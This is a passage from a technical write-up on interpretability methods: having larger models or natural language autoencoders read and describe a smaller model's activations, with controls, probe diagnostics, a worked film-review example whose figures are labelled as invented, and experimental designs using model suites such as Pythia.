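The oracles' stated confidence is useless for telling whether a reading is right. Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time, which accounts for its calibration error of 0.78. Qwen3.6 27B was more confident on average when it was wrong. Stated confidence was no more reliable in the two larger oracles than in the two smaller ones, but the four differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the effect of size.

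Agreement and forced choice both show that the oracles have information about their own reliability. Forced choice also shows that they can often identify the right word even when they don't write it in a free answer. Most wrong free answers were generic words like "secret" or "password" rather than any of the 20 candidates, and these generic words take probability away from the right answer. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't list the candidates and has to rely on agreement. Bauer and colleagues found that this can work well. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time, while answers that at least 80% of ten samples agreed on were right 94.3% of the time, though only 19.4% of cases passed this filter.

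High agreement can still be misleading if the reader is strongly biased toward one answer. A model that associates Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan may give that answer 20 times out of 20, whatever the target has learned. The secret-word task hardly tests this, because nothing in the prompt suggests one word over another. Even so, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLA for Qwen2.5 7B mentioned "book" in 40% of its descriptions of copies whose secret was a different word. Such bias also weakens Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rule of thumb of trusting claims that recur across neighboring tokens.

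### Readings that text inversion can't explain

Some readings clearly depend on more than the text. The clearest case is the secret-word test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. Three copies of a model, each with its own secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), processed the same prompt, which contained none of those words. An NLA gave a different answer for each copy. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the NLA named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

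Text inversion would have produced the same answer for all three copies, and so would the reader's own knowledge, because neither the text nor the reader changed. The test covers only three common words, in models trained to represent one of them throughout a conversation, so it shows what a reader can do under favorable conditions. The readers were also the same size as their targets.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. In some runs they gave it the text, and in others only an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations that Qwen3 8B had computed while processing the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. If the NLA had only rebuilt the text, its descriptions shouldn't have had this advantage. The activations apparently contain conclusions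 about the writer that Qwen3 8B doesn't use when asked directly. But the NLA, which had extra training, may have drawn some of these conclusions itself from clues in the activations.

The same task would be a poor test of a larger reader. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3 8B when both had only the text. A reader that capable could reconstruct the essay from Qwen3 8B's activations, identify the writer's native language itself, and report it as something Qwen3 8B had inferred. The answer would be correct about the writer even if Qwen3 8B had inferred nothing about their native language.

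### Controls for the source of an answer

Accuracy becomes more informative when the experimenter also finds out what the reader would have answered without the target's help. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of oracles include a run without activations, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve. A text-only run and activations swapped in from elsewhere cover the remaining possibilities. The table shows whether the reader's answer should stay the same, depending on where it came from:

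| Source of the original answer | Text only | No activation | Activation from another text | Same text, another target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question and the reader's own knowledge | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The input text, rebuilt from the activation | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Something specific to the target | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The last row assumes that the reader can't work out the answer from the text and that the two targets differ on the point in question. In practice, answers will vary from run to run, so the experimenter should repeat each reading and compare rates.

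The text-only run should give the text to the reader, not the target. A larger reader has to beat its own text-only score, which will usually be higher than the small model's. In the text-only run, the reader should also get the same practice at short answers, or enough room for long ones, so that answer style doesn't decide the comparison.

Leaving out the activation shows how much the reader can guess from the question. But an empty slot is unlike anything in the reader's training, which may itself cause odd answers. Substituting the target's average activation is probably less disruptive, because its form is familiar, and it still contains no information about the particular text.

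When the experimenter swaps in an activation from another text, the reader's answer should change to fit that text. If it doesn't, the answer came from the question or the reader. But a reader that relies on text inversion passes this test easily, so the experimenter also needs activations from another target that has processed the same text. Fine-tuned copies of the original target are the best choice because one map will often work for both the original and the copies. An unrelated model would need a second map, which could itself change the answer.

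An experimenter without a fine-tuned copy can look for inputs to which the target and the reader respond differently, as Li and colleagues suggest. When the target is small and the reader is large, the target's mistakes are a good place to start. If the target consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a good reader of its activations should report "Sydney", but a benchmark would mark "Canberra" as correct.

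## Tests that separate the causes

A control can show that a wrong answer came from the reader's own knowledge, but not why the right answer was missing. For a property to appear in a description, the target's activation has to contain it, the larger model has to represent it, the map has to preserve it, and the reader has to put it into words. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer.

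An experimenter can find the step that failed by checking all four steps on the same texts. A probe trained on the target's activations (the target's probe) shows whether the property is there. The experimenter also trains a probe on the larger model's activations (the reader's probe). Its accuracy on the larger model's own activations shows whether that model represents the property, and its accuracy on mapped activations shows whether the map transfers it. The fourth check is whether the larger model's description states the property correctly.

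| Target's probe | Reader's probe, own activations | Reader's probe, mapped activations | Description | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Either | Either | Wrong | The activation lacks the property, or holds it in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Wrong | The larger model has no counterpart |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Wrong | The map loses the property or puts it in the wrong place |
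| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Wrong, and as the reader would expect | The reader's knowledge overrides the activation |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Wrong or vague, with no such pattern | The reader can't use what it receives, or has learned not to report it |
| Fails | Either | Either | Right | The reader probably worked out the answer from the text or already knew it |

When the larger model's description is correct but a probe on the smaller model fails, the mismatch is easy to overlook because people rarely investigate correct answers. Text-only and swapped-activation controls can confirm where the answer came from.

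### A misread film review

Suppose a target with 410 million parameters processes 100 film reviews, and a reader with 12 billion parameters describes the activation at the end of each one. The experimenter wants to know whether the description gives the reviewer's verdict correctly. Half of the films are famously good and half famously bad, and each half has 25 favorable and 25 unfavorable reviews. A film's reputation therefore says nothing about the verdict, and guessing gives 50%. Both probes learned from reviews of other films. The results (all invented) are:

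| Test | Correct out of 100 | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target's probe | 86 | 3.5 |
| Reader's probe, own activations | 94 | 2.4 |
| Reader's probe, mapped activations | 81 | 3.9 |
| Reader's description | 58 | 4.9 |

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the one that an unlimited supply of similar reviews would give. For an accuracy p measured on n examples, it is

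√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 examples, the standard error of an accuracy is 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 3 points at 90%. The description's 58% is 1.6 standard errors above guessing, so the reader may have no access to the verdict. The difference between two accuracies near 50%, measured on separate sets of 100 examples, has a standard error of about 7 points, so a difference below about 14 points could easily be chance.

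All the results come from the same reviews, so it is better to count disagreements using McNemar's test, as Li and colleagues did for their comparisons on PersonaQA. Suppose that for 31 reviews the reader's probe is right on the mapped activation and the description is wrong, and that the reverse is true for 8. If both were equally accurate, the 39 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. If the drop from 86 to 81 comes from 11 disagreements in one direction and 6 in the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so there's no good evidence that the map lost anything.

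*Structured but Silent* (2026) gives real figures of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B, though without a second model as reader. The task was to assign each of 920 queries three labels for the capabilities it requires. Probes on the model's activations got all three labels right for 94% of the queries, compared with 68% for its written answers. The probes alone were right for 29.6% of the queries and the written answers alone for 3.6%, so the probes were clearly more accurate on this task.

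In the film example, the large drop comes after the map, so the reader is the main suspect. Splitting the reviews by reputation shows what it does:

| Correct | Verdict fits the film's reputation | Verdict contradicts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader's probe, mapped activations | 41 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Reader's description | 46 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

The description matches the film's reputation for 84 of the 100 reviews (46 it gets right among those that agree with the reputation and 38 it gets wrong among those that contradict it). The probe's results are evidence that the map did not cause this pattern. If good films mostly got good reviews in the texts used to fit the map, least squares could have turned a good film's title into a favorable verdict. But then the probe would also have done badly on reviews that contradict the reputation, and it didn't.

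The reputation might still have come from the target, which a probe for reputation on the target's activations can test. Suppose the probe gets 54 of 100 right, which is consistent with guessing. The activations then probably carry the title but not the reputation, and the reader adds the reputation from its own training. Finally, the experimenter replaces each title with an invented one and runs the target again. If the description now gets 38 of the 50 contradictory reviews right instead of 12, this diagnosis is fairly secure.

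If the reader's probe instead scores 94 on the reader's own activations but 55 on mapped ones, the experimenter should refit the map before attributing the failure to the reader.

### Patterns with more than one explanation

When the target's probe fails, the experimenter can try more training examples, a small nonlinear probe, and other tokens and layers. The experimenter can also check whether the target's answers depend on the property. If they do, the target must represent the property somewhere. A very small target may not have learned it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia 70M got between 30% and 67% right on a task where the Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B all got at least 92.9%.

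A successful probe can mislead too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives a wrong answer although the right one is readable from its activations. A trained probe counted 27% to 31% of the failures as readable, depending on the model, but a probe trained on randomized labels still counted 10% to 15%. The result also depended on the decoding method. Two other methods agreed on only 36% to 59% of the cases that either one counted as readable. An experimenter should therefore use the same kind of probe, with the same amount of training data, for both models, so that a difference between the probes isn't mistaken for a difference between the models.

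The probe may also have learned something correlated with the property instead of the property itself. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes to identify the secret word of fine-tuned Qwen3 8B models, and the probes were almost always right. But they note that activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the copy. Testing the film probes on new films avoids this problem.

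If the reader's probe fails on the larger model's own activations, that model may lack the concept, or it may have the concept but lack a fact. For example, a larger model whose training data never mentioned Alice doesn't represent "Norway" at her name, even though it has a concept of Norway. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by training the probe on sentences that state where someone comes from. If the probe works on new sentences of this kind, the larger model has the concept, and the two models differ only in the facts they store about Alice. The experimenter can then use the same probe to test whether the map carries "Norway" over from the target's activation.

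When all the probes succeed but the description is wrong in a way that no expectation explains, the experimenter can have the reader choose from a list of answers, as Torrielli and colleagues did. If the reader then does clearly better than chance, the property has reached it and the error comes from how it answers.

### When two causes occur together

Suppose instead that the reader's probe drops from 94 to 70 on mapped activations and the description also follows the films' reputations. Then both the map and the reader are at fault. The experimenter can see how much each contributes by improving one step and leaving the others unchanged. Li, Guo and colleagues did this when they replaced their 70B reader's random projection with a fitted one.

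A step may have been at fault even if repairing it changes nothing. For example, if the reader always follows a film's reputation, even a perfect map won't improve its answers. It makes sense to test the new map on films the reader doesn't know, because it has no expectations about them.

The same symptom can also have different causes in different models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied false details in NLA descriptions and distinguished a storage gap, where the activation doesn't contain the detail, from a readout gap, where the activation contains it but the NLA fails to state it. For a public NLA that reads Qwen2.5 7B, the details were mostly missing from the activation. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. In an artificial marketplace task with known answers, probes read some details correctly 55% to 72% of the time,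 but the NLA stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

Dingeto then trained the target model, Pythia 160M, to keep chosen content easy for a probe to read. New probes could then read that content reliably, and a newly trained NLA stated it correctly 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never. Missing or unreadable content in the target's representations was therefore part of the problem, but even with the content available, the NLA failed to state it correctly in more than half of cases.

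### A published diagnosis

Bersia and Gaintseva's study of blind spots is the closest published example of combining tests to locate a fault. On the copies of Qwen3 8B trained most heavily to hint at a secret word, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on copies with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same secret. All three kinds of oracle read the same targets, so the information was available to all of them.

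A probe could still find the word in the failing oracles' activations, but the word often ranked low when Bersia and Gaintseva applied the oracle's own output layer to the same activations. They then removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most, which is causal evidence that the changes in those layers suppress the word.

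The study also included targets with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". Oracles trained on "leaf" copies gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and oracles trained on "moon" copies did the opposite. A weak signal in the target can't explain this reversal, because both kinds of oracle read the same models. However, the targets and oracles were all versions of Qwen3 8B, so there was no need to test for missing counterparts or a bad map.

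### Checking that the target uses the property

Even when a description passes every test and is right, the target may not use the information it describes. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) gives an example from grammar. In "Anna promised Ben to leave", Anna is the one who will leave. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe identified the right person in sentences of this type every time, but the model's answers were right only 79% of the time. A reader that reported the right person from the activation would be correct about what the activation contains but often wrong about what the model would answer.

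*Universal Activation Verbalizer* calls its descriptions a readout of the representation, not a causal explanation. To test a causal claim, the experimenter has to change the activation in the target and see whether the output changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld stress that such a test is separate from the explanation. The test doesn't use the reader or the map, so their errors can't make a false description look true.

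In the film example, the experimenter could have the target continue each review with a rating out of ten. The target's probe gives a direction for the verdict. The experimenter takes a favorable and an unfavorable review, swaps the strength of that direction between their activations, and leaves everything else in place. If the target uses the verdict, the first rating should fall and the second should rise. Three comparisons help to interpret the result:

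- Changing a random direction by the same amount shows how much any disturbance affects the ratings.
- Swapping a property that the probe reads equally well but that shouldn't matter, such as whether the review mentions the director, shows whether the effect is specific to the verdict.
- Swapping the whole activation shows how much this token and layer can affect the rating at all.

If swapping the whole activation also leaves the rating unchanged, the experimenter has probably chosen the wrong token or layer. If swapping the whole activation changes the rating but swapping only the verdict direction doesn't, the target may use the verdict in a different form from the one the probe found. The description "this is a favorable review" would then be true of the activation, but there would be no evidence that it explains the rating.

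This check is also useful before a long diagnosis, because if the target doesn't use the property for the behavior in question, it matters less why the reader missed it.

### Varying size and training data separately

The tests so far locate the fault in one pair of models. Testing whether larger readers are generally worse requires models that differ only in size, which are rare. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 language models from 10 families and found that similarity depended mostly on release date and family, not size. Comparing a small older model with a large recent one therefore mixes several causes.

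The Pythia models come closest to differing only in size. *Pythia* (2023) introduced them in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. An experimenter could use Pythia 160M as the target and train the 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models in the same way to read its representations. Pythia 1B could be left out because, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), it is the only model in the suite trained in a different number format.

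The baseline should be a reader of the target's own size from another training run, because even two such models don't have identical features. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs for each of five sizes up to 410M parameters. The runs differ in both their random starting weights and how they divide the training text into sequences, so comparing them measures the combined effect.

Varying only the training data requires models of the same size trained on different texts. The Pythia project made such models by repeating the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. If a retrained target predicts "she" where the original model predicts "he", a reader based on the original model should output "she".

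Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, released models that vary both size and data: 25 training corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three runs of each. One corpus, Dolma 1.7, comes in versions with and without computer code. A target trained on the full version could have four readers:

| | Trained with code | Trained without code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same size as the target | Baseline, from another run | Only the data differ |
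| Larger than the target | Only the size differs | Both differ |

The readers trained without code should lack counterparts for many of the target's features for code, but not for those for ordinary prose. The experimenter can therefore run every test on both kinds of text, with prose as the control. Teaching two copies of the target opposite versions of the same facts would add questions with known answers.

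With the target fixed, the cost of different data is the drop in accuracy from the left column to the right. To see whether size makes this worse, the experimenter compares the drop for the two sizes:

interaction = (drop for the larger readers) − (drop for the same-size readers)

A positive interaction means that different training data harm the larger reader more. Probe results can then suggest why. If the reader's probe fails on the reader's own activations for code, the reader lacks counterparts to the smaller model's representations. If all the probes do well but the larger reader's answers match its prior knowledge instead of the planted facts, that knowledge is overriding the activation.

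No published study appears to have run this full design, and the available models limit it. *DataDecide* trains every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so a model with 1 billion parameters has processed nearly seven times as much text as one with 150 million, and size is not the only difference between them. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) has the same problem with its models of 80 million and 760 million parameters, which it trained on several kinds of data to compare their prediction errors. The amount of text may matter less than the kind. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text in the same language were more alike than models trained on different languages, although a change of language is an extreme case.

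A model with 1 billion parameters may also be too weak to write useful descriptions. The probes don't depend on its writing, so the tests for missing counterparts and a bad map would still work.

Estimating the interaction takes far more examples than estimating a single accuracy. The interaction combines four accuracies, so with 100 separate examples for each and accuracies near 50%, its standard error is √4 × 5 = 10 points. With 1,600 examples for each, it falls to 2.5 points. Using the same examples for all four readers usually lowers it further. More examples don't reduce the differences between training runs. The experimenter needs several runs of every model to account for those, but *DataDecide* stopped the second and third runs early for models below 1 billion parameters.
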